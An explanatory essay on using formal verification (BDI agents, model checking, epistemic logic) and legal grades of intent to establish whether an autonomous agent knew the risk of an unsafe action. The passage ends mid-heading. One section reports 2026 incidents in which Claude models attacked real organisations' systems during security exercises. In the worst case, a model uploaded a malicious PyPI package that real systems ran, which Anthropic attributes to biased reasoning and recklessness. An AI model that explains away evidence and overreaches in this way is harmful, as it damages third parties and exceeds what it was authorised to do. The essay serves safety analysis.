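# Formally verifying what an autonomous agent believed when it took an unsafe action

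## What it means to choose an unsafe action with knowledge of the risk

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to establish how a computer system can behave. For ordinary software, this means establishing what the program does and when. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) points out that autonomous agents, which receive observations and choose actions for themselves, also raise the question of why they chose an action. A delivery robot is an agent in this sense, and so is a language model that runs commands on a computer. After an agent does something dangerous, asking why usually means asking whether it knew the risk when it acted.

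Whether an agent knew the risk of its action determines what needs fixing. Suppose a robot injures someone. If nobody could have foreseen the danger, the injury was an accident, and there may be little to fix. If the danger was foreseeable but the robot had no information about it, the designers left something out and probably bear much of the blame. If the robot had the information and acted anyway, the fault lies in how it chooses actions, so a better sensor won't help much. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies this distinction to manufacturers, arguing that it is reasonable to hold the makers of agents that cause harm intentionally to a higher standard than the makers of agents that do so negligently or by accident.

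In 2026 the AI company Anthropic changed its answer to this question in under two months. Several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed most of this to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the simulation. On that reading, the failure was mainly operational, and so were most of the fixes (checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs, and telling the model which systems are off limits).

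By September, after looking more closely at the same actions, Anthropic no longer held that view. It now attributed them to "biased reasoning", in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both are faults in the model that call for changes to training and testing. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

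### Four conditions

"It acted knowing the risk" bundles several claims together, and an investigator can be right about most of them and still wrong about the whole. Pulled apart, they are these:

1. Content: the agent had information that this action could cause this harm.
2. Time: it had that information at the moment of choice.
3. Degree: the risk was large enough to count.
4. Use: the information could affect the choice, and a safer action was open.

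An agent may have less of the relevant information than it first appears to. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model in the Anthropic incidents, correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It then assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and the exercise network could reach it. So the model had the information that the company was real, but less clearly the information that nobody had authorised the attack, which is what makes the attack a wrong done to someone. When Anthropic replayed the episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often.

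The word "had" is also ambiguous. It may refer to a stored belief or to available knowledge, and an agent can have either without the other. A stored belief is a statement that the agent's program treats as true at a given moment, and it may be false. Available knowledge is whatever is true in every situation compatible with the agent's observations, whether or not the agent works it out.

Ashton (2021) argues in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that a result is intended only if the agent intended it when it acted, but that moment can be hard to identify. Ashton's example is *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about a cryptocurrency exchange on which one party's trading program had sold at roughly 250 times the going rate. The programmer had entered that price nine months earlier, as a fallback for a market with no data. The court reasoned that the programs were deterministic,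 always giving the same output for the same input, and therefore considered the programmer's state of mind when writing the code. This approach is much less suitable for an agent that learned its behaviour, since no programmer chose that behaviour. Anything the agent reports after the harm is, at best, evidence of what it intended when it acted.

The degree of risk depends on the severity of the harm as well as its probability. Ashton observes that a 0.5% chance of breaking a window differs from a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Risk also accumulates with repetition. If each of *n* independent actions carries a probability *p* of harm, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a risk of one in ten thousand taken ten thousand times, that is about 63%. A robot could face a negligible risk at each crossing while its owner, who sends it over thousands of them, faces a serious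 one. Any analysis therefore has to specify whose choices it covers and how many.

People most often forget the condition that the agent must use its information about the risk when choosing an action. For example, a robot's maintenance log might contain the entry "front sensor unreliable", while its route planner never reads the log. The robot stores the warning, but the warning cannot affect its choice of route. It would be odd to say that this robot knowingly took the risk.

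The condition requires only that the information *could* affect the choice. An agent that receives a warning and overrides it still satisfies the condition, and is the clearest case of a knowing choice. But it may look identical from outside to an agent that the warning could not have affected, because the warning changes neither agent's action. When Anthropic edited the record of Claude Mythos 5's PyPI attack to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed. Unambiguous evidence did make it stop, which suggests that information could affect its actions, but that the evidence had to be very strong.

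The requirement of a safer option rules out cases like one that Ashton borrows from the legal literature. An adult in a burning tower throws a child from the window, knowing that the fall will probably kill the child and that the smoke probably will if the child stays. The adult knows the risk but has no safer option.

Philosophers define moral responsibility in a similar way. In the version Ashton discusses, responsibility requires that the agent chose freely, that its action caused the outcome, and that it was aware of the situation, the consequences and the better alternatives. Some philosophers also require awareness of the action's moral significance. Ashton omits this requirement for machines, on the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse, and the four conditions omit it too.

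### How the law grades awareness

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that many US states have adapted, defines four grades of criminal culpability. A person acts purposely when causing the result is their conscious object, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain to follow. A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A person acts negligently when they are unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it. Proof of a higher grade also establishes those below it.

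Courthouse News reported two driving examples from Justice Elena Kagan. A driver who steers at a hated neighbour, wanting to hit him, acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and drives on anyway acts with knowledge, even though he would have preferred an empty road. A reckless driver isn't sure of hitting anyone but consciously takes a substantial chance of it. A negligent driver never notices the danger. These differences can affect sentencing. In *Borden v. United States*, Kagan (2021) concluded that an offence requiring only recklessness could not count towards a 15-year minimum sentence.

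Acting "knowing the risk" differs from acting "knowingly" in the Code's sense. Someone who is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk, but not practically certain of the harm, acts recklessly. So an agent that meets all four conditions has done at least the machine counterpart of something reckless, assuming that nothing justified the risk, and may have done something worse. Most of the argument about autonomous systems will be over whether an agent was reckless or negligent. The danger can be exactly the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the agent was aware of it.

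Under another provision of the Code, where an offence requires knowledge of some fact, awareness of a high probability of that fact is enough, unless the person "actually believes that it does not exist". A sincere mistake can therefore rule out knowledge even when the evidence pointed the other way, which benefits people who deceive themselves. Courts partly address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which they sometimes treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as equivalent to knowing it. A similar doctrine seems to be needed for agents with biased reasoning, though it is far from clear what "deliberate" would mean for a neural network.

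Negligence requires an outside standard, usually the reasonable person. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes holding AI systems to the same standard, and points out that the reasonable person is not the average person, who sometimes texts while driving. Ashton is more doubtful. People can judge fairly well what others should have noticed because they share senses and experience with them. They probably can't do this for an algorithm, which can have almost any design and may lack any particular piece of common sense.

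### Direct and oblique intent for algorithms

Ashton's own contribution is to restate intent in terms that someone could test on an algorithm. Write *D* for the agent, *a* for its action and *x* for a result. *D* directly intends *x* by doing *a* if

- *D* could have done something other than *a*;
- *D* is capable of observing or inferring *x*;
- *a* can foreseeably cause *x*, according to *D*'s own estimate;
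- *D* aims at *x*.

The last clause is the most important and the weakest. In the 2021 version, an aim could be implicit if *D* had alternatives that were less likely, by its own estimate, to cause *x*. Taken literally, this means that everyone who drives to work aims at a crash, since staying at home was safer. Ashton anticipated the problem, noting that a very safe autonomous vehicle might never leave the garage. A later revision replaced the clause with a counterfactual test, under which *D* aims at *x* if it would have chosen a different action had *a* been unable to bring *x* about. Commuters would still drive to work if driving could not cause a crash, so under this test they do not aim at one.

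Oblique intent covers side effects. *D* obliquely intends *x* if it directly intends some other result *y* by doing *a*, and is almost certain at the time that *x* will follow, either from *a* alone or from *a* together with *y*. The standard example is someone who plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money. If the bomb has only a 0.1 probability of exploding, planting it is not almost certain to kill the passengers. But the bomber intends the explosion, which is almost certain to kill them, so on Ashton's definition he obliquely intends their deaths. The Code's definition of "knowingly" requires practical certainty that the conduct will cause the result, and on its bare wording it would miss this case. Ashton also considers a bomber who doesn't know that his device is a dud. His intent is the same, because it depends on his own estimate of the odds. The revised definition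 adds an exception for agents that were trying to prevent the result, such as a surgical robot that attempts a nearly hopeless operation and loses the patient.

Oblique intent is practical for studying learned systems because the investigator doesn't have to work out what the agent wanted, only that it wanted something other than the harm. But it requires the agent to have believed that the harm was nearly certain. Many dangerous choices carry a much smaller risk, such as one in fifty, and an agent can knowingly take that risk without intending the harm either directly or obliquely.

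The Code's grades are tests for people, and Ashton's definitions for algorithms adapt criminal law developed for human defendants. Algorithms are not legal persons and cannot commit crimes, so for a machine the grades can only measure how much awareness lay behind an action. Legal scholars disagree about whether even that makes sense, though all those cited here ultimately place the blame on people. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that it does, because legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of anyone's inner life, and courts already infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations. They disagree with Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further and treats the goal that engineers built into a system as evidence about the engineers. For example,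 an instruction to maximise engagement at all costs might suggest that whoever wrote it was reckless or negligent.

### Runs, "always" and "eventually"

Formal methods consider every possible course of events rather than the single account considered in a courtroom. A run is one complete course of events, step by step, of the agent and its surroundings. Model checking automatically checks whether a formula holds in every run that a system, or a model of it, allows. Ordinary testing covers only some runs, which may not be representative. If a model checker finds a run that breaks the formula, it returns that run as a counterexample.

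The formulas mainly use two operators to describe time. "Always", written □, means that something holds at every moment from now on. "Eventually", written ◊, means that it holds at some moment, without specifying when. Fisher, Dennis and Webster use both in their example of a satellite. They could not establish that the satellite always believes it is on its path, because a broken fuel line can knock it off. But one can hope to establish that whenever it leaves the path, it eventually recognises this.

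Here is a formula from their work on unmanned aircraft, slightly abbreviated:

□ (B taxiing → B clearance)

The formula means "always, if the agent believes it is taxiing, then it believes it has clearance to taxi." The letter B marks a stored belief, and the arrow means "if … then". The formula has no term for whether the control tower gave clearance, so an aircraft that taxies because it mistook a message for clearance still satisfies it.

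Fisher, Dennis and Webster regard this as a strength. Nobody can model the real world completely, but a model checker can examine every choice that the agent might make, given what it believes. They claim that the approach can separate accidental from deliberate danger, since the agent either knew about the danger and went ahead or had beliefs that were not accurate enough, which makes it "innocent". This division is rather coarse compared with the Code's four grades. An agent with inaccurate beliefs may not have knowingly chosen the danger, but someone could still have been negligent in letting it hold those beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster do recognise that the accuracy of the beliefs needs separate analysis.

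### A robot at a crossing

A small example illustrates the difficulties. A delivery robot reaches a crossing, where there may or may not be a person. Its one sensor either works or is stuck on "clear", so there are four possible situations. The robot has no other source of information about the crossing or the sensor. It stores the belief "clear" and enters if the reading is "clear", and stores the belief "person" and waits if the reading is "person".

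| Person at the crossing? | Sensor | Reading | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Works | "clear" | Enters |
| Yes | Works | "person" | Waits |
| No | Stuck | "clear" | Enters |
| Yes | Stuck | "clear" | Enters and hits the person |

One day the situation in the last row occurs. Anyone who had run a model checker on this table beforehand with the formula "always, the robot hits nobody" would have got exactly that row as a counterexample and learned that the program can hit someone. This doesn't show whether the *robot* entered knowing the risk. Its stored belief was "clear", which was false, and its reading was also "clear", as it would have been at an empty crossing. The table doesn't include how often the sensor sticks, so the size of the risk is unknown, as is whether a robot of this design had any information about it. The robot could physically have waited in every row, but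 nothing in the program would have made it wait after a reading of "clear".

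## Beliefs written in the program: verifying BDI agents

A programmer can make the crossing robot's beliefs readable by building it as a BDI agent, a program that keeps explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions and chooses its plans from them. Its beliefs are its information, possibly incomplete or wrong, about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now and the steps it has chosen to pursue them. An investigator can find out what the agent believed at some moment by reading its list of beliefs, and a model checker can examine that list at every moment of every run.

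BDI agents usually share a machine with other software. On a satellite, for instance, conventional control software steers, while the agent makes larger decisions, such as where to go and how to handle a fault. The control software works with numbers, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, and the agent works with statements, such as "a thruster is broken". A layer of code between them, called the abstraction layer, turns the numbers into statements. Almost everything the agent believes about the outside world comes through that layer.

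### How a BDI agent runs

A BDI agent repeats a short cycle. It takes in percepts (statements that reach it from its sensors), updates its beliefs, reads any messages, picks an intention to work on, selects a plan for it and carries out the next step. Here are two plans for the crossing robot in Gwendolen, a BDI language that Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues use in much of their verification work:

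```
+!crossed [achieve] : {B clear}  ← enter, +crossed;
+!crossed [achieve] : {B person} ← *clear;
```

Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger, `+!crossed`, means the robot has taken on the goal of having crossed. The guard, in braces, is what the robot must believe for the plan to apply. The body, after the arrow, lists the steps. In the first plan, the robot drives in and then adds `crossed` to its beliefs. In the second, the asterisk suspends the plan until the robot believes `clear`. The label `achieve` means the robot keeps choosing plans for this goal until it believes it has crossed.

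Suppose the sensor reads "person". The robot adds the belief `person`, only the second guard holds, and the robot waits. When the reading changes to "clear", the robot swaps one belief for the other and the second plan finishes. The goal is still open, so the robot chooses a plan again. This time the first guard holds, and the robot enters.

Nothing here checks that the robot has crossed. The plan adds the belief `crossed` after the step `enter`, whether or not the wheels turned. *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) describes a search robot that tracks its location in the same way, and even updates it before moving. The paper warns that this would be dangerous in practice.

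### What the model checker can test

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes the MCAPL framework for checking such programs. The framework has two parts: AIL, a toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages in Java, and AJPF, a model checker. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a special virtual machine that can go back to any point where the program could have taken another path, and then try that path. The agent's program runs in its interpreter, the interpreter runs on this virtual machine, and AJPF checks every run against a formula. Because AJPF checks the executable program itself, an approach called program model checking, nobody has to write a separate description of the program that might be wrong.

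AJPF's formulas use □, ◊ and the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", plus five operators for the agent and its surroundings:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B *f* | *f* follows from the agent's beliefs, by the programming language's own rules of inference |
| G *f* | *f* is one of the agent's goals |
| I *f* | *f* is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A *f* | the last action that changed the surroundings was *f*, and this agent took it |
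| P *f* | *f* is a percept that holds in the surroundings (for instance, in a simulation of them) |

The belief operator queries the program's own state and involves no theory of mind. It normally uses the same procedure the agent uses to test the guards of its plans, so the same things count as beliefs in the checker and in the program. This includes derived beliefs. For example, the search robot has a rule that the area is empty if no square is left to rule out. Once the rule applies, the robot believes the area is empty, even though no line of code stored that statement.

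The B operator tests only whether a belief is in the agent's belief list. If the entry "front sensor unreliable" from the robot's maintenance log is in that list, the robot believes it in AJPF's sense, even if no plan has it in a guard. A formula containing B can therefore establish that an agent had the information at a given time, but establishing that the information could affect the choice also requires examining the plans.

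AJPF's language also allows only a single atomic statement, such as `clear`, after the B. It cannot express "the robot believes that entering will eventually cause harm", or one agent's beliefs about another's. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, the ideal safety property is that an agent never intends a goal if it believes that achieving it will eventually lead to something bad. To check anything like this in AJPF, a programmer has to represent the whole forecast as one atomic statement, such as `safe`.

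### Why check choices and not outcomes

The usual safety property is □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens" (¬ means "not"). Checking it requires a model of the agent's surroundings as well as the agent. Dennis and colleagues argue against attempting this because no model of the surroundings can be complete, so any guarantee will depend on assumptions about them. These assumptions tend to end up deep in the model's code, where the people relying on the guarantee, and sometimes even the modellers, can't see them.

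The agent's decisions are much easier to cover. Control software handles everything continuous, so the agent chooses among a finite number of options, usually based on yes-or-no information, and a model checker can go through them all.

Another premise, from *Verifying autonomous systems*, is that people regard someone's behaviour as safe if that person took account of all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they thought possible. Aircraft certification requires even less, and usually just assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. With a BDI agent, nobody has to assume this, because its choices can be inspected.

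The conclusion is that verification should establish that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. The first two premises seem right. The comparison with people is less convincing because it depends on what "competently" means. A driver who never looks left is not competent, however sensibly he acts on what he sees, and this kind of check doesn't test whether the agent looks.

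The method still has to supply the agent with inputs. Dennis and colleagues work out which percepts the program can receive, then have the model checker try every combination of them. Their assumptions about which inputs may arrive and when form the perception model. This model is deliberately crude, and in one example it even includes a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time, which a faulty sensor could report.

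Any further assumption about the world is stated explicitly in the formula. The search robot looks for one trapped person on a three-by-three grid. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. This result concerns only the program. To prove that the robot will find the person, they had to add the assumptions that its sensors are accurate, its motors work, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, since the robot and the person might keep missing each other.

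### The satellite study

The largest example is satellite control code that its developers had not written with verification in mind. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation in low Earth orbit. It has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch to the second if the first ruptures. The developers had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent broke hardware at chosen moments, and in a test facility, where they could push satellites off course by hand.

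To find the possible inputs, Dennis and colleagues read through the abstraction layer and noted every statement it could add to or remove from the agent's beliefs. The statements were of four kinds, covering whether the satellite was close to a position, whether a thruster was broken, which of two fuel lines a thruster was using, and whether a plan for reaching a position was available. Each time the agent acted, a stand-in for the outside world gave it a random selection of these statements, and AJPF explored every possible selection.

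Even four kinds of input produce a huge number of combinations. To reduce them, the team let the inputs change only when the agent acted, as if reasoning took no time, and for a single satellite they considered only one target position, the middle of a line. All the results below also assume that the agent eventually gets a plan when it asks for one, and that it eventually believes it is in position after carrying out a plan.

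| Thrusters that can fail | What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 12 seconds |
| x | The same, if a switch of fuel line always works and the fault never forces the agent to abort | 2,754 | 9 minutes 4 seconds |
| x, y and z | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

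These figures come from the journal version. The preprint gives 10 seconds for the first row, 2,890 states in 7 minutes 19 seconds for the second, and the same figures for the third. The second result holds only if the y and z thrusters never break. Adding the conditions for those two made the problem too large to set up in a reasonable time. The time can also grow faster than the number of states. When the search robot's grid grew from nine squares to 36, the number of states rose from 52 to 187, but the time rose from 31 seconds to 14 minutes because the interpreter was slow at applying the robot's rules.

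Model checking found errors that the testing had missed, which arose when information changed very quickly. In one case, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when it received news that another thruster had broken. In another, it had repaired a thruster and then received a report that the thruster was broken again. The team added plans to cover such cases. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes another bug, in which a message asking the satellite to go somewhere else arrived during a repair, and the satellite could end up trying to move to two places at once. A tester could easily miss these bugs because they depend on two events happening in an unlucky order. A model checker tries every order that its perception model allows.

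The results have limited relevance to whether the agent knew of the risk. They concern what the agent eventually comes to believe if its equipment works correctly, and none of them shows that the agent avoided an action it believed to be dangerous.

### A property for the crossing robot

An adaptive cruise control, also by Dennis and colleagues, comes closer. Its agent tries to drive at the speed limit, and accelerates if it believes that the car ahead is a safe distance away and that the driver is neither braking nor accelerating. In about seven minutes and 7,127 states, AJPF proved

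□ (A accelerate → B safe)

or "whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is at a safe distance". The equivalent for the crossing robot is

□ (A enter → B clear)

The robot's perception model has two inputs, "clear" and "person". If the reading is "person", the guard of the first plan fails and the robot stays where it is. If the reading is "clear", the robot enters with `clear` in its belief list. The formula therefore holds in all four situations in the robot's table. In one of them the robot hits someone, but the formula has no term for the collision. Three of the situations produce the same reading, "clear", so the model checker cannot distinguish them.

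That is the verdict if the robot takes one reading and the story ends there. Suppose that it crosses, drives on, and reaches another crossing where someone is standing. It now believes `person` and no longer believes `clear`. But the action operator refers to the last action taken, which is still `enter`. So "A enter" is true, "B clear" is false, and AJPF reports a violation by a robot that is waiting patiently at the kerb. (The cruise control probably avoids this problem because it brakes as soon as it stops believing `safe`, which makes braking its last action.)

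The formula has to refer to the beliefs the robot held when it chose to enter. One solution is to require "A enter → B clear" only up to and including the first moment at which "A enter" is true. AJPF's "release" operator does this by letting a requirement lapse once some event has happened. AJPF generally checks formulas at the end of a full reasoning cycle. In the cycle described earlier, the robot senses first and acts last, so at the first check after it enters, it still has the beliefs it acted on, and the corrected formula passes.

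The formula would not mean the same thing for every agent, though. Dennis and colleagues let whoever writes the interpreter decide where in the cycle the checks happen. If the robot took a new reading between acting and the check, the formula would compare its action with beliefs it formed afterwards. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of the language with an extra operator for an action the agent intends to take. That operator looks better suited to this purpose, because it can represent the agent's choice before the action happens.

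### Verifying ethical choices

An agent knowingly takes a risk in the full sense only if it had a safer option, but a formula about one action and one belief ignores the alternatives. Work on ethical choice accounts for them. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an ethical policy into a BDI agent's plan selection. They verified that the agent chooses the available plan it believes is most ethical. In an earlier version of this work, the agent carried out a plan it knew to be unethical only if it had no ethical one, and it then chose the least unethical.

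Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, did something similar for a "consequence engine", a component that vets a robot's actions before the robot takes them. The engine simulates each available action and records what would happen to humans and to the robot, without distinguishing one human from another. It scores each outcome by severity, then keeps only the actions that are best for humans and, among those, the ones that are best for the robot. The robot picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

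They tested this on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot and two simulated humans. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could save a human by getting in the way. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human. It did prove that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, the robot never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

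The second human still fell into the hole 72% of the time. The robot could not detect that anyone was in danger until the humans had moved. By then it had gone to the far corner of the grid, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way. The robot did nothing that it believed to be wrong. The fault lies in the design of the engine, which simulates only one action ahead and so could not have predicted that the harmless first move to the corner would leave the robot unable to help.

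The researchers added the beliefs in that property, "in danger" and "safe path", as percepts only so that AJPF could refer to them. They had no effect on what the program did, because the robot's choices came from the engine's simulation. The robot had the belief that a human was in danger in the same way that the delivery robot had its maintenance log.

A second test avoids this problem by checking the engine on its own. The researchers gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. Each action had 16 possible combinations, and AJPF explored all 65,536 ways of assigning them to the four actions. It proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. This is very nearly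 the condition about a safer option, written as logic. An investigator with this result would know that whenever the engine let a human end up in the hole, it had predicted no way of avoiding it. To get this result, the researchers first had to make the engine store its predictions and selections as beliefs.

None of this establishes that the priorities are good, since the engine takes them as given. Fernandes and colleagues verified that when their autonomous taxi can't avoid a crash, it hits the obstacle that will do the least damage to the taxi itself. Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* what properties such a system should have. They point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and doubt that asking stakeholders for their values is enough to guarantee a correct system.

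### Three objections

Not believing that something is dangerous is different from believing that it is safe. Dennis and colleagues blur the two when they state their proposal. Their formula, □B¬bad, requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, but they explain it as meaning that the agent never believes something bad happens, which an agent with no beliefs would satisfy. Suppose the robot's sensor returns no reading, so the robot believes neither `clear` nor `person`. If a programmer had written the first guard as "does not believe `person`", the robot would drive in. It would satisfy □ (A enter → ¬B person) but violate □ (A enter → B clear).

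The reply is that AJPF can express both formulas, so people should use the stronger one, as the cruise control study did. This seems to be a good answer, but an agent that acts only on a positive belief in safety will stand still whenever it lacks one, so a robot with a failed sensor will never cross the road. Because both formulas are possible, readers also need to see which one was used to interpret the result "the agent never chose what it believed to be unsafe".

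A more serious worry is that a belief's name means only what the perception code makes it mean. If someone changed `clear` to any unused name throughout the program and the formula, AJPF would return the same verdict. On the satellite, `broken` means that the fuel pressure at a thruster's output has fallen below 1. After the agent switches fuel lines, the abstraction layer waits a while and then withdraws `broken` without checking the pressure. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores the belief, but until then the agent believes the thruster works because a programmer assumed that switching lines would fix it.

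The cruise control shows how much can hide behind a name. Its belief `safe` comes from a formula for the distance that a car needs in order to stop. Consider a car travelling at speed *v* that accelerates at rate *a* for the whole of its reaction time *t*, and then brakes at rate *b*. Before it stops, it covers

*v*²/2*b* + (*a*/*b* + 1)(*at*²/2 + *tv*)

The formula printed in the paper lacks the final term, *tv*, which is the distance the car covers at its original speed before it starts to brake. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, the printed formula gives a result at least 15 metres too short. This may well be a misprint that never affected the code. But AJPF would have given the same verdict either way, because it takes `safe` as an input and does not check how it was calculated.

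Dennis and colleagues accept the general point. They say they assume `safe` is correct and are not trying to redo the safety analysis, which Loos and colleagues had already carried out with a different method. This division of work is reasonable. The model checker shows that the agent acted on a belief with a certain name, but not what the agent believed. The abstraction layer is ordinary code, so an investigator can find out exactly what `broken` meant on the day of an accident by reading that code or proving something separate about it.

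The last objection is that a program passes trivially if it never records danger. Without the code that stores `person`, the robot will never enter while believing `person`. The stronger formula is just as easy to satisfy trivially, because a robot with a permanent belief in `clear` will always believe `clear` when it enters, even if there are people in its way.

More checks can catch both tricks. One is to ask AJPF to prove that the robot never believes `person`. For a healthy program the proof should fail, and the counterexample will be a run in which the belief does arise. Another uses the percept operator:

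□ (P person → ◊ B person)

This means that whenever the percept `person` is present, the robot eventually believes `person`. A robot that can't store `person` fails this check. A robot that stores `person` but permanently believes `clear` will sometimes enter while believing both, so it fails the earlier, weaker formula.

A careless perception model can have the same effect as a careless program. Dennis and colleagues note that if they had not supplied the percept of seeing a human, they could have checked the search robot only in runs where it never saw anyone. Many properties about what it does on finding someone would then have been trivially true. They therefore list the inputs next to each result, so a reader can see, for example, that thrusters y and z never failed in the second satellite check.

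These checks cover only hazards that somebody thought to include. If the robot has no sensor for people and no term for them, every formula about its beliefs may pass, and the verdict will be accurate because the robot didn't believe anyone was there. A designer could even leave the sensor out on purpose so that the robot never knowingly hit anyone, but that is a question about the designer's blame, not the robot's beliefs.

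## Knowledge as what the observations rule out: epistemic model checking

A BDI agent's list of beliefs contains only what its programmer thought to name. Instead of using this list, another family of methods computes the agent's available knowledge, which is whatever is true in every situation compatible with its observations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who can hear her yard but can't see it. A hen in the yard always clucks, and a dog never barks. If Zoe hears clucking, the only remaining possibilities are a hen alone and a hen with a dog. She knows there is a hen, because both possibilities include one, but she doesn't know whether there is also a dog. Knowledge in this sense requires information that rules out every possibility of error, a standard the entry describes as very stringent.

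Epistemic model checking ("epistemic" means "concerning knowledge") applies this definition automatically to every run of a model.

### Interpreted systems

The usual model is an interpreted system. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007) report in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* that several groups of computer scientists developed interpreted systems independently. Building one for the crossing robot takes four steps.

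1. Give each agent a set of local states. A local state is everything the agent has to go on at some moment. For the robot, this is the reading, "clear" or "person".
2. Do the same for the environment, which covers everything outside the agents. Here its state is whether someone is at the crossing and whether the sensor works.
3. Combine these into global states, which are snapshots of the whole system. Three facts with two values each make eight possible global states.
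4. Specify how the system starts, which actions each agent may take in each local state, and how the actions change the states. A global state is reachable if some run leads to it.

At the moment when the robot has its reading and hasn't yet moved, only four of the eight global states are reachable. For example, a working sensor never reads "person" at an empty crossing. These are the four rows of the robot's table, and it helps to give them letters:

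| State | Person at the crossing? | Sensor | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Works | "clear" |
| B | Yes | Works | "person" |
| C | No | Stuck | "clear" |
| D | Yes | Stuck | "clear" |

An agent *i* cannot tell state *s* from state *t* if its local state is the same in both. The robot cannot tell A, C and D apart, because its reading is "clear" in all three. The operator K, for "knows", then has an exact definition:

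K*ᵢ f* is true in state *s* if *f* is true in every reachable state that agent *i* cannot tell from *s*.

No agent can tell a state from itself, so *s* is always among the states to check, and whatever an agent knows is therefore true. A stored belief, however, can be false. The robot that hit someone believed `clear`, but the crossing wasn't clear, so the robot cannot have known that it was.

### Computing what the robot knows

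MCMAS is a model checker for interpreted systems, developed mainly at Imperial College London. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi describe its algorithm for K in *MCMAS*. The algorithm finds the states where a statement is false, adds every reachable state that the agent cannot tell from one of those, and returns the remaining reachable states, which are the ones where the agent knows the statement.

Here is the algorithm applied to two statements about the crossing:

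| Step | "The crossing is clear" | "Someone is at the crossing" |
|---|---|---|
| Find the states where the statement is false | B, D | A, C |
| Add the states the robot cannot tell from these | A, B, C, D | A, C, D |
| Return what is left | None | B |

So when the robot reads "person", it knows that someone is there. When it reads "clear", three situations remain possible and one of them contains a person, so it doesn't know whether the crossing is clear.

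The robot never knows that the crossing is clear, even in state A, where the crossing is empty and the sensor works. It has no way of telling that the sensor works. The BDI version of the robot passed the check "whenever it enters, it believes the crossing is clear". The corresponding formula for knowledge,

□ (enter → K clear)

fails, and it fails on every entry, including the harmless ones. The only robot with this sensor that could satisfy it is one that never enters. Nearly every real sensor can fail, so as a standard of safe conduct this formula is far too strict.

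K can be far too lenient a test of whether an agent was aware of a risk. In the usual logic of K, an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't know it. When the robot reads "clear", it doesn't know that the crossing is clear, so it "knows" that it cannot rule out a person. This is formally correct because K clear is false in A, C and D. But nothing in the robot's program represents this doubt, and by the same reasoning, any agent with an imperfect sensor would know about nearly every risk it takes.

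The missing ingredient is how likely each situation is. MCK, a model checker from the University of New South Wales, can supply it in some cases. UNSW's *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014) describes an operator for the probability that an agent should assign to a statement, given what it has observed. Suppose that someone is at the crossing one time in ten, and that the sensor is stuck, independently, one time in a hundred. The probability that someone is there when the robot reads "clear" is then

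(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

or about one in 900. If the sensor is stuck one time in ten, it rises to about one in 90. K gives the same answer in both cases, although a court asking whether a risk was substantial might well treat them differently. MCK's probability operator is limited, however. It works only for a single agent and at a fixed number of steps from the start, and somebody has to supply the probabilities.

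### Leaving out the stuck sensor

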